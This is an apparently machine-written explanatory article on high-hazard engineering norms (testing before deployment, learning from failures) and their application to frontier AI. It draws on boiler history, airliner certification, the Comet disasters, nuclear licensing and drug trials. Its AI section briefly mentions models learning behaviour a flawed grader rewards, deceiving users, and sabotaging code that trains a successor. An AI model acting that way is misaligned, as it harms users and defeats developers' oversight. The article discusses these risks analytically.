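# Safety-critical engineering norms and their application to advanced AI: testing before deployment and learning from failed prototypes

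## What are the safety norms of high-hazard engineering?

High-hazard engineering is the design and operation of machines that can kill many people when they fail, such as airliners, nuclear reactors and spacecraft. Engineers and regulators in these fields have developed norms for introducing new designs, mostly in response to disasters. Some of these norms are law and some are only habit. Almost all of these fields expect engineers to test a new design before the public has to rely on it and, after a serious failure, to find the cause and change the next design before carrying on.

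People are now debating whether the same norms can or should govern the most capable AI systems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists nuclear power and aviation among the technologies researchers often compare with AI. That comparison is hard to judge without knowing what the norms require, where they came from and how developers make an AI model.

### The vocabulary

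A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or do severe damage. Nancy Leveson's *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on a radiation machine that massively overdosed six people, gives medical devices, aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapons as examples. Engineers in this tradition use "safety" more narrowly than AI researchers, who apply it to a wide range of harms. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, keep the older usage, in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to it. On this view, nobody can call a component safe by itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and it evaluates software only as part of a particular airplane.

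A steam boiler illustrates the other terms. A failure mode is a particular way a design can fail, such as a riveted seam cracking or a safety valve sticking. A hazard is a state of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a boiler with a cracked seam, under pressure, below an occupied factory floor. The same boiler in an empty field has the same failure mode but is much less of a hazard. An accident is the event in which the harm happens. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, as when the crack leaks and the engineer notices in time to put out the boiler's fire. A precursor is an earlier, milder event with the same cause as a later accident. One event can be both a near miss and a precursor, and often nobody recognises the precursor until the accident has happened.

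A prototype is an early working example of a design that engineers build to learn from before they commit to production. The modern American boiler code, in the text the Wisconsin Legislature publishes, sometimes requires manufacturers to build and test a full-sized sample to establish how much pressure to allow.

### Six norms

Safety engineering includes at least six norms, and an industry can follow some while neglecting others.

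1. Test before deployment. A design must pass tests before members of the public come near it.
2. Widen exposure in stages. The first uses are the mildest, and each success permits a slightly harder one.
3. Stop and explain a serious failure. Work halts until investigators know how the failure became possible.
4. Carry the lesson into the next design. The explanation changes the drawings, the materials or the rules.
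5. Put the burden of proof on the developer. Whoever wants to use a new design has to show that it is safe; the regulator does not have to show that it is dangerous.
6. Have someone independent check. A person with no stake in approval examines the evidence.

The main norms discussed here are testing before deployment and learning from failed prototypes. The second means that engineers explain why an earlier design failed and apply the lesson before a successor goes ahead. Aviation supplies the standard example of each. A new airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has approved the design, and in 1954 the Comet, the first jet airliner, was grounded after crashes while investigators looked for the cause.

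Aviation also offers the clearest example of staged exposure. In *The Right Stuff for AI*, former flight test engineer Michael O'Connor describes "envelope expansion", in which test crews begin in the conditions where they most trust the design and their models of it. After taxi tests, the first flight is often just a takeoff, a short circuit of the airfield and a landing. The crews then move step by step to higher speeds and harder conditions, and the results set the limits within which ordinary pilots may fly.

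Testing is only one part of a longer process, which Bloomfield and Rushby divide into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do in it, and search for hazards. They write safety requirements to address those hazards and check that the requirements cover them. Next they specify how the system will work, build it, and verify that it meets the requirements. Finally, they write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from the verification step. The mistakes happen earlier, when engineers decide which hazards the requirements must cover. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Tests derived from a list of hazards will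 usually miss a hazard that isn't on the list, which is a large part of the reason that explaining failures is a separate norm.

### How boilers taught the norms

Steam boilers killed many people before any of these norms took effect in the United States, and the norms were introduced piecemeal. Leveson (1994), in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, compared this history with that of the computers that were then taking over the control of dangerous machinery.

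Work on boiler safety began with finding out why boilers exploded. After a boiler explosion on the steamboat Helen McGregor killed perhaps sixty people at Memphis in 1830, the US Treasury agreed to pay the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate the cause of such explosions. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the investigators built a small glass boiler to compare the true water level with the gauge reading, and blew up other boilers in an abandoned quarry. When they added water to an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, contradicting a respected theory that the water would instantly turn into explosive steam. The quarry tests also showed that a slow rise in pressure was just as deadly as a sudden jump, which rivermen had believed was the only way a boiler could burst.

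These findings were slow to reach the people who ran the boats. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) note in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a draft economic history, that only 500 copies of the report appeared outside the Institute's own journal. Confusion about the causes persisted until at least 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a print run of 10,000.

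Independent checking went wrong in a different way. Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after the steamboat Moselle blew up near Cincinnati and killed more than 150 people. The law required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria, and their only pay was a five-dollar fee from the boat's owner. Langlois and colleagues found no effect on the rate of explosions.

The second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service and ended the owners' payments to inspectors. It also introduced a yearly test in which inspectors filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working level. In 1853 there were 0.0022 explosions per million person-miles of travel on the western rivers, compared with 0.0095 expected from the earlier trend. In 1860 the rate was again 0.0022, compared with an expected 0.0037. The law probably caused much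 of the sudden drop, but explosions per person-mile had already fallen about tenfold between 1825 and 1852, which Langlois and colleagues attribute to better equipment and management. The boiler code that the Wisconsin Legislature publishes still sets the minimum test pressure at one and a half times the allowed working pressure.

Boilers on land had no such federal regime, and they kept exploding. More than 2,000 exploded in the 1880s, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The explosion that changed the rules killed 58 people and injured 117 at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on March 20, 1905.

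The Brockton explosion is instructive because the boiler had passed inspection. According to The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), inspectors tested it at 150 pounds per square inch when it was new, in 1891, and an inspector who examined the inside in December 1904 found no defects. The New England Historical Society reports that it was running at 80 pounds on the morning of the explosion, below its rated 90. The shell had lap joints, in which overlapping steel plates are riveted together. A crack seems to have started on the hidden face of the overlap and spread through the plate. Until such a crack breaks through, an inspector cannot see it and the boiler does not leak.

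The company that published the magazine The Locomotive had insured and inspected this boiler, so it had an obvious reason to call the crack undetectable. But the five boiler experts at the inquest, two of them state inspectors, agreed. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible, but laid the moral responsibility on "the man who devised this particular type of boiler."

If that was right, another inspection of the same kind would have achieved very little, and the remedy had to be a different joint. Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. ASME's *Engineering History* reports that the society formed a committee in 1911 and published a national code in 1915, which most states later wrote into law. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Inspection of Riveted Boilers*, the code's 1971 edition allowed riveted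 lap joints along the length of a shell only up to 100 pounds of pressure and 36 inches across, half the Brockton boiler's 72 inches.

The committee's covering letter, reprinted in the California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916), asks for a permanent body to revise the rules as the technology advances and to hear all interested parties at least every two years. It also promises manufacturers that the rules will not depart too far from existing practice. California's draft orders make the same compromise. An inspector with a state certificate had to examine and stamp each new boiler before installation, and the builder of any special type had to submit the plans for approval, but an older boiler could stay in service if it passed an inspection. New designs therefore incorporated the lesson of Brockton long before all the boilers in service did.

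A few steam enthusiasts on the railway-preservation forum that reproduces The Locomotive's article doubt that this was the right lesson. They argue, with little documentation, that the cracks started because punching the rivet holes hardened the surrounding metal. If they are right, the new rules still removed the danger, because the shops that made the newer joints no longer punched their holes, but the rules also penalised a type of seam that a careful builder could have made safely.

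Common standards and a burden of proof on developers took longer to establish. Each state set its own rules, and one official reported seeing a boiler with 22 stamps. State inspectors founded a National Board in 1919 with the aim of one code, one inspector and one stamp, as quoted in Paul Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. South Carolina did not adopt a boiler law until 2005, after twenty bills in thirty years, according to the National Board. The state's law puts the burden of proof on the developer, requiring anyone who wants to install a boiler of special design to show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it is as safe as one that follows the regulations.

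### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Some writers define the term more narrowly. Hatz, for example, uses "Frontier AI" for highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities.

Work begins with a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network processes huge amounts of text, code and other data, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. If it gave probability *p* to the fragment that actually came next, its error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to one. The training software repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. A run can take months on many thousands of chips. Programmers do not write out how the model should respond to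 a given request at any stage.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored well. If the grader rewards the wrong behaviour, the model will learn that behaviour. Programs can grade mathematical answers and code, but developers rely on human raters or other models to grade tone and judgement. In much of this training, the model works as an agent, running commands, editing files and using tools over many steps.

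Evaluation means testing what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, and how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users. Developers usually start evaluating intermediate snapshots of the model before training ends. Next, in internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model. This may start well before release and may continue even if the model is never released. At release, the developer either keeps the weights and sells access, which it can later withdraw, or publishes the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo.

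No stage of AI development corresponds exactly to a prototype. The AI model that a company tests can be the same file it later deploys, whereas a boiler on the test stand is a different object from the one in the factory. A snapshot, a model that never leaves the company and a model already on sale can each serve as the prototype for a later model.

A successor is any later model that draws on an earlier one's weights, data or methods. A developer may train an existing model's weights further, in which case the new model starts out with the old one's dispositions. It may instead pretrain a new network but reuse the data, graders and training tasks, so that a fault in a grader comes back even though none of the weights do. Or it may train a new model on an older model's outputs, which can pass on the older model's habits. Version numbers and names are a poor guide to how much has changed,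 since a developer may change the number only slightly after heavy retraining, or give a new name to a model that is mostly the same.

Finally, a model can do harm before release, as a steamboat could before entering service. The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816, on the Washington's trial run, and struck nearly all of the crew. A model under training or evaluation may already be running programs, and if its test environment has a route to the internet, its actions can reach other people's computers. Staff who use the model internally may give it access to the company's code, including the code that trains its successor, where a mistake or sabotage could spread. Someone can also steal the model's weights as soon as they exist.

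## How is a new design tested before the public is exposed to it?

An airliner needs a design approval, called a type certificate, before it can carry passengers. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), this is one of several required approvals. The manufacturer must also prove that it can reproduce the design faithfully, each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, and the airline and pilots need their own certificates.

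Type certification of a new aircraft takes years, and tests supply only part of the evidence. The strictest requirement is that certain failures happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly that long, so engineers estimate the failure rate by analysing parts they already understand.

### Requirements and hazards

Bloomfield and Rushby's eight-step outline begins with the environment and the requirements. For an autopilot, they say the environment includes the airframe, the weather, the people involved and the sensors, including how and how often the sensors fail. A requirement describes an effect on that environment, such as holding altitude within some range, without specifying how the system will achieve it.

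The manufacturer also has to agree with the FAA on which rules apply. For a large airliner, most of them come from part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. When a design has a novel feature that the regulations do not cover, the FAA writes "special conditions" for it, which can be slow. Safran, a French manufacturer, applied in 2020 to certify an electric motor for small aircraft. The engine rules dated from 1965 and assumed that engines burn fuel. The FAA did not publish proposed conditions for the motor for public comment until 2024. Some applicants told the National Academies committee that they had felt obliged to avoid new features, even ones that might have made the aircraft safer, because there was no accepted way to show compliance.

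Engineers next search for hazards, in what the industry calls a functional hazard assessment. They take each function of the aircraft and ask what would happen if it stopped, worked wrongly, or worked when nobody wanted it to. If the airspeed display goes blank, for example, the pilots know they have a problem and can turn to a backup. A plausible but wrong speed could lead them to stall the aircraft, so engineers treat it as a separate failure condition. Complicated equipment sometimes has simple failure conditions. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular of guidance for manufacturers, gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The system's software may be complex, but its possible failures are limited to false alarms, misleading information and missing warnings.

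The engineers then place each failure condition in one of five classes, and the class determines how rare the condition must be. The last column of this table gives the matching software level from a separate industry standard, discussed below.

| Class | Typical worst effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour (approximate) | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
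| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

In the fifth of the eight steps, engineers check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and they may have to return to the first step as a result. If they add equipment to put out fires in the electronics bay, for example, they have to consider what happens when that equipment fails. They also have to look at combinations of failure conditions, because several that count as minor on their own can be catastrophic together.

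### One in a billion

The rule behind the table is section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). It requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure can cause it. The FAA's circular explains how to satisfy this legal requirement but is not itself law. A manufacturer may propose a different method, but following the circular is the surest route to approval.

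"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure condition to occur in the entire service life of all aircraft of the type. The circular translates this into an average probability of about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. British regulators derived that number for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused 10 percent of them. All such faults together should therefore cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every possible catastrophe to check this was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

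10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

These inputs are rough. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the aviation magazine Vertical, starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s and reaches the same target only by also requiring an improvement on the historical record. The figure of 100 failure conditions was an assumption, and a modern airliner could well have more.

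The target also allows more accidents than it seems to. A fleet of 2,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, accumulates 150 million hours. One failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 14 percent chance of occurring in that time, but 100 of them would cause about 15 accidents. The FAA does not treat the figures as goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since Concorde because airliners have remained acceptably safe in service. This is presumably in part because most failure conditions stay well below the limit.

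The FAA also does not usually accept a calculation alone. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a manufacturer cannot dismiss it by quoting a tiny probability. The ban on catastrophic single failures applies however reliable the part is. The main exception is for failures that any experienced person would agree will not occur, and a manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue for that exception.

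### A small fault tree

Engineers look for dangerous failures with a failure modes and effects analysis, which starts with each component and traces how its failure would affect the system and the aircraft. This analysis usually covers only the main ways a component fails, and it can miss an unusual failure, such as an intermittent short circuit that the monitoring equipment misreads. Engineers also use a fault tree, which starts with a catastrophe and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

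Suppose that an aircraft has two flight-control computers, A and B. Either can keep the aircraft under control, and losing both is catastrophic. Each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both on a one-hour flight is

P(A) × P(B) = 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which is ten times better than the rule demands. Now suppose that both computers draw on one power supply, which fails once in ten million hours. The fault tree gains a second branch:

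P(A) × P(B) + P(supply) = 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The system now fails a hundred times too often and breaks the ban on single failures. A third computer would not help, because it would lose power along with the other two. If each computer has an independent power supply, the total falls back to about 10⁻¹⁰.

Losing the power supply is an example of a common cause, a single event that defeats several supposedly independent parts. If a fraction β of one computer's failures also disable the other, the probability of losing both is roughly 10⁻¹⁰ + β × 10⁻⁵. To keep this below 10⁻⁹, β must be less than about one in 11,000. Staying below that limit therefore depends almost entirely on the computers failing independently, and the circular describes three separate searches for common causes. Engineers look at equipment installed close together, at outside events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre,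 and at shared mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance.

Unnoticed failures can do similar damage. If B is a backup that can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, there is about a 1 percent chance that it has failed by the end of that interval. The probability of losing both computers in the next hour is then 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷. Checking every ten hours lowers it to 10⁻⁹. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that revised section 25.1309, the FAA acknowledged that its earlier regulations did not stop it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure plus one more could be catastrophic. The new rule followed accidents and incidents to which hidden failures had contributed. It limits both the chance that the hidden failure is present and the chance of the second failure.

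Engineers can measure the inputs to this kind of calculation. If 1,000 computers run for 1,000 hours each, a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours will produce about ten failures, which is enough for a usable estimate. No practical test could measure a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ directly. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the measured rates, which they can do only because they know how the parts are connected and have searched for unintended connections. Component data are still imprecise, and the FAA may accept a result of up to three in a billion as close enough to one in a billion.

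Human error is harder to include in the analysis because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors. The analysis instead assumes that the crew will respond correctly if specialists judge the warning recognisable and the workload reasonable. If either is in doubt, simulator or flight tests may be needed. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to have manufacturers document more clearly their assumptions about pilots' response times.

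### Software

This arithmetic does not work for software, because software does not wear out and a mistake in it is present in every copy. Two computers running the same program can make the same error at the same moment, so the program is a common cause of failure. Engineers usually cannot test software exhaustively either, because a complex system connected to other complex systems has too many possible states. The FAA instead accepts "development assurance", evidence that the developers took care in proportion to the harm an error could cause.

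The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which RTCA, an American standards body, published in 2011. It has no objectives for level E, 26 for level D and 71 for level A, and someone other than the developer has to check 30 of the 71. Developers write requirements, trace them through the design to the code, and test the program against them. They also measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At level C the tests have to run every statement, and at level A they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program raises the panels that slow an aircraft after landing only if the wheels are turning and the landing gear is carrying weight. One pair of tests must differ only in the wheel signal and another pair only in the weight signal, and the outcome must change within each pair.

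Bloomfield and Rushby call the verification methods quite elementary, since they are mainly code reviews, static analysis (automated checks of the code without running it) and testing. These methods are also slow and expensive. They work because the program can be checked against a specification written by people who know what each part is for.

The FAA approves software only as part of an aircraft, because a program's safety depends on how the aircraft uses it as well as on the quality of its code. An error in a program that calculates altitude may endanger no one if the program only feeds the map on a passenger's screen, but the same error can make an autopilot fly the aircraft into the ground. To choose the right software level, engineers have to know which sensors supply the program, what its output controls and what the pilots will do when it fails. All of that can change when a manufacturer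 moves the program to another aircraft, even if the code stays the same.

### Tests on the ground and in the air

Physical tests show whether the analysis describes the real aircraft. Engineers calculate the limit load, the greatest load they expect in service, and multiply it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. The structure must carry the ultimate load for three seconds without failing. Manufacturers usually put a complete airframe in a rig and bend the wings upwards. In 1995 the wings of a Boeing 777 broke at 154 percent of limit load, just above the requirement. In 2006 a wing of the Airbus A380 broke just below the requirement. Airbus strengthened the design slightly and showed by analysis, without breaking a second wing, that it complied. Regulators could accept this because the small shortfall also showed how accurate Airbus's calculations were.

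In flight, flutter is the clearest reason to expand the envelope step by step. Flutter occurs when the airflow feeds energy into a vibrating wing or tail, and it can tear the part off within seconds. At each speed, the crew makes the structure vibrate and engineers measure how quickly the vibration dies away. If the result matches the prediction, the crew flies slightly faster on the next test; otherwise, the engineers first have to find out why. Engineers must also show by analysis that the aircraft is free of flutter at up to 15 percent above its design diving speed, which gives a margin beyond the fastest test flights. Other flights test stalls, vibration and high-speed handling, which each have their own rules in Lexaris' copy of the regulations, *14 CFR Part 25*.

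The FAA then authorises official test flights, and its own pilots may fly on them. A rule for small aircraft, since replaced but preserved in an online *Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)*, required a root-cause analysis and corrective action for any failure condition that appeared during these tests, even a minor one.

These flights may not carry paying customers. In 2021 a company asked the FAA for permission to gather data on commercial cargo flights using a largely self-flying experimental aircraft with a safety pilot on board. It argued that separate test flights would cost too much and might not represent real operations. The FAA refused in June 2022, as it had refused similar requests before. The National Academies committee did not take a side but thought the case raised the general question of how a developer can collect enough realistic experience to win approval when it cannot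 operate without that approval. Some companies have worked with the US military or started flying in other countries.

Once the FAA finds that the design meets every rule on the agreed list, it issues the type certificate. The FAA authorises employees of the manufacturer to make many of these findings on its behalf. The analyses, test reports and compliance statements together serve roughly the same purpose as a safety case, the last of Bloomfield and Rushby's steps.

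### Changes to an approved design

Manufacturers often change an approved design instead of starting again. The FAA (2000) gave this trend as its reason for tightening the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, which determines how much of the old approval a new version can keep.

The current text, in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, requires the change, and every area of the aircraft that it affects, to meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies. But the exceptions are broad. Older rules can still apply if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, in areas that the change does not affect, or where the newer rule would be impractical or add little to safety. A change automatically counts as significant if it alters the general configuration or the principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold. The manufacturer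 needs a new type certificate only when the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from scratch.

A new version of an aircraft can combine parts that the FAA approved under the rules of different decades. The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017, was a version of an aircraft it first certified in 1967.

There is a reasonable case for inheritance. A part that has flown for millions of hours comes with better evidence than any new test could supply, and replacing it would introduce unknowns. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the purpose of the rule is to evaluate the change and its effects, not to recertify the whole product. The main argument against inheritance, also in that notice, is that small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original aircraft, which is why the FAA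 needed a stricter rule in 2000. The rule now requires the FAA to consider each change together with the relevant earlier ones.

How much of a changed design is re-examined depends largely on which areas the manufacturer identifies as affected. A change elsewhere may give an unchanged component a different job, and if nobody notices, the component won't be re-examined. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) recommended a standard method for deciding which areas are affected and reviewing that decision repeatedly as the design develops. The committee grew out of a law that Congress passed after the 737 MAX crashes, and its recommendations do not bind the FAA.

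### Nuclear reactors

Developers cannot put a commercial reactor through the accidents that matter most, so reactor licensing relies even more on analysis. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies a rule, 10 CFR 50.43(e), to designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled reactors it licensed before 1997 or that use innovative means of staying safe. The eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications* gives developers two ways to comply. They can demonstrate each safety feature, and how the features affect one another, through analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination, if there are enough data to check the analytical tools. Or they can test a prototype plant over a sufficient range of normal conditions and specified accidents. The legal definition in the eCFR requires a prototype plant to resemble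 the standard design in all features and size, though it may have extra protection for staff and neighbours during the tests.

American law does not require a full-sized prototype, even for a novel reactor. NuScale, which designs small reactors, tested its cooling system in a one-third-scale model with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, and the NRC certified its design in 2023 before anyone had built the reactor. This is defensible if the physics carries over from the model to the full-sized plant, so the law requires data for checking the analytical tools.

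In October 2026 the NRC added another route, allowing developers to support an application with results from demonstration reactors authorised by the US Department of Energy or Department of War. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements, and must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The change could encourage developers to build more demonstration reactors, which would produce more direct evidence. It is also part of a wider push for faster licensing. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports that President Trump's orders of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to finish approvals of new designs, and that critics said his administration was weakening the agency's independence.

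### New drugs

Drug developers can calculate less in advance, because nobody designed the human body and nobody can reliably predict from its parts how it will react to a new molecule. They instead test a drug on progressively larger groups of people. After laboratory and animal studies, they give it to a few dozen people in a phase 1 trial, often healthy volunteers, to check for harmful effects and find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they typically give it to up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works. In phase 3, which may involve thousands, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. Even a large phase 3 trial can miss a rare side effect, so regulators continue to collect reports of side effects after approval.

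A London trial in March 2006 showed how the first step could go wrong. The German company TeGenero had developed TGN1412, an antibody that stimulated the immune system's T cells, in the hope of treating leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Monkeys had tolerated 500 times the volunteers' dose, relative to body weight. Six healthy men received the drug at intervals of about ten minutes, which left almost no time to see how the first reacted before the last had his infusion. Within hours, all six had a violent immune reaction and their organs began to fail. They survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. British researchers later found that the relevant T cells in the monkeys lacked the receptor that the drug targets in humans, so the animal results were falsely reassuring.

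An expert group under Gordon Duff, a British medical scientist, investigated the reaction to TGN1412 for the UK government. For new drugs with similar risks, it recommended that researchers dose one volunteer first and wait before dosing the next. It also recommended basing the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, as well as on the amount animals tolerate. European guidelines adopted both recommendations in 2007. Waiting between volunteers would probably have confined the reaction to one man, though it would not have helped researchers predict it.

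## Must a failure be understood before the next design goes ahead?

European regulators changed the dosing rules in 2007, before anyone had fully explained why TeGenero's monkey tests had been misleading. Aviation regulators also often act to limit harm after a crash before they understand its cause. American law requires airlines to deal with a known unsafe condition before an affected aircraft flies again, but it does not require a full explanation of the accident first. Someone therefore has to judge how much explanation is enough. British officials misjudged this in 1954, and a second airliner was lost.

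### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet began carrying passengers for the British airline BOAC in May 1952. It cruised at up to about 40,000 feet, far higher than the propeller airliners of the time, so the air inside pushed much harder on the cabin walls. The cabin stretched during each climb and relaxed during each descent. Repeated stretching can cause fatigue, in which a crack slowly grows in metal that would easily carry the same load once.

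De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin for fatigue in 1953, when the aircraft was already in service. A section of the cabin lasted about 18,000 pressure cycles, well beyond the number of flights the company expected from each aircraft. But the company had already used the same section for strength tests, at up to twice the normal pressure. Those tests had slightly stretched the metal where the stress was highest, which made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft in service.

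On January 10, 1954, a BOAC Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, soon after leaving Rome, and all 35 people on board died. The aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights. BOAC suspended its Comet services, and a committee listed possible causes while the Royal Navy searched the seabed for wreckage. Fire seemed the most likely cause, and de Havilland made dozens of modifications. Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, told the government that nobody had established a definite cause but that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Comet returned to service on March 23.

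Sixteen days later, a Comet on a South African Airways flight from Rome to Cairo broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. It had made only 900 pressurised flights. The government then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank of water. Engineers pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of a flight, while jacks flexed the wings. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a failing cabin would only split. With compressed air, it would have exploded and destroyed the evidence. The aircraft had made 1,221 flights before the test. After another 1,836 simulated flights, 3,057 in all, the cabin split at the corner of a window. The measured stress near the corners was about 70 percent of what would break the metal in a single pull, much higher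 than de Havilland had calculated.

The navy then recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof that had a fatigue crack at the corner of an opening for a radio aerial. A public inquiry under Lord Cohen concluded that fatigue had destroyed that aircraft and probably the second one, whose wreckage lay too deep to recover. It did not blame the officials who had let the Comet fly again.

One fatigue test was weak evidence because cabins of the same design failed after very different numbers of cycles. Even leaving aside the test section that had been accidentally strengthened, the cabin in the tank lasted more than three times as long as the one lost near Naples. Manufacturers now apply large safety margins to fatigue results and test separate airframes for fatigue and strength. The Comet 4, which entered service in 1958, had a thicker skin and reshaped windows.

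Designers also adopted "fail-safe" structures, in which neighbouring parts can carry the load if one part cracks, at least until an inspector finds the damage. These structures can protect passengers even if engineers wrongly predict where the first crack will start.

### Who investigates, and who can give orders

Countries investigate airline crashes under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, first adopted the annex in 1951. It makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and excludes any attempt "to apportion blame or liability". The country where the crash happened normally leads, and the countries that designed, built, registered or operated the aircraft can take part. Courts may still assign blame in separate proceedings, but the annex restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit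 recordings outside the investigation. Pilots and engineers have good reason to withhold information if they expect what they tell investigators to be used to convict them.

Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report within a year if possible. It does not require anyone to ground similar aircraft in the meantime.

In the United States, the investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress created it in 1967 within the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and made it fully separate in 1974. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that it was separated because the department's own regulation might have contributed to an accident. For example, after an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 lost a door plug in flight in January 2024, the NTSB mainly blamed Boeing's failure to train and supervise its workers, but it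 also found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

The NTSB can only recommend changes. The Department of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed to it but may refuse them. According to the NTSB, recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. The rate was lower for its aviation office in 2025, when the office closed 17 recommendations as acceptably resolved and 8 as not.

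Under part 39 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA issues a binding order, called an airworthiness directive, when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft, engines or propellers of the same design. A directive may require an inspection, a replacement part or a limit on how pilots fly. It may also ground a fleet, as one did with the Boeing 787 in 2013. Part 39 does not mention root cause, and the FAA often describes a directive as "interim action" while the manufacturer works on a permanent remedy.

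### The collision over Washington

The aftermath of the midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport on January 29, 2025, shows the difference between recommending and ordering. An Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided as the jet came in to land, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft.

Within six weeks of the crash, the NTSB had found that a helicopter route passed too close to one of the runway approaches and issued two urgent recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation acted on them at once, almost a year before the investigation ended. In January 2026, the board adopted 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* summarises the probable cause as a combination of the route's position, an overloaded control tower that lost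 track of the traffic, and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about instrument errors. The FAA's failure to adopt earlier recommendations contributed.

One of those recommendations concerned ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. Aircraft in busy airspace already had to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their own position, although the military had an exemption. *NTSB supports revised House aviation safety bill* (Funk, 2026) reports that the NTSB had recommended ADS-B In since 2008. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had been using it.

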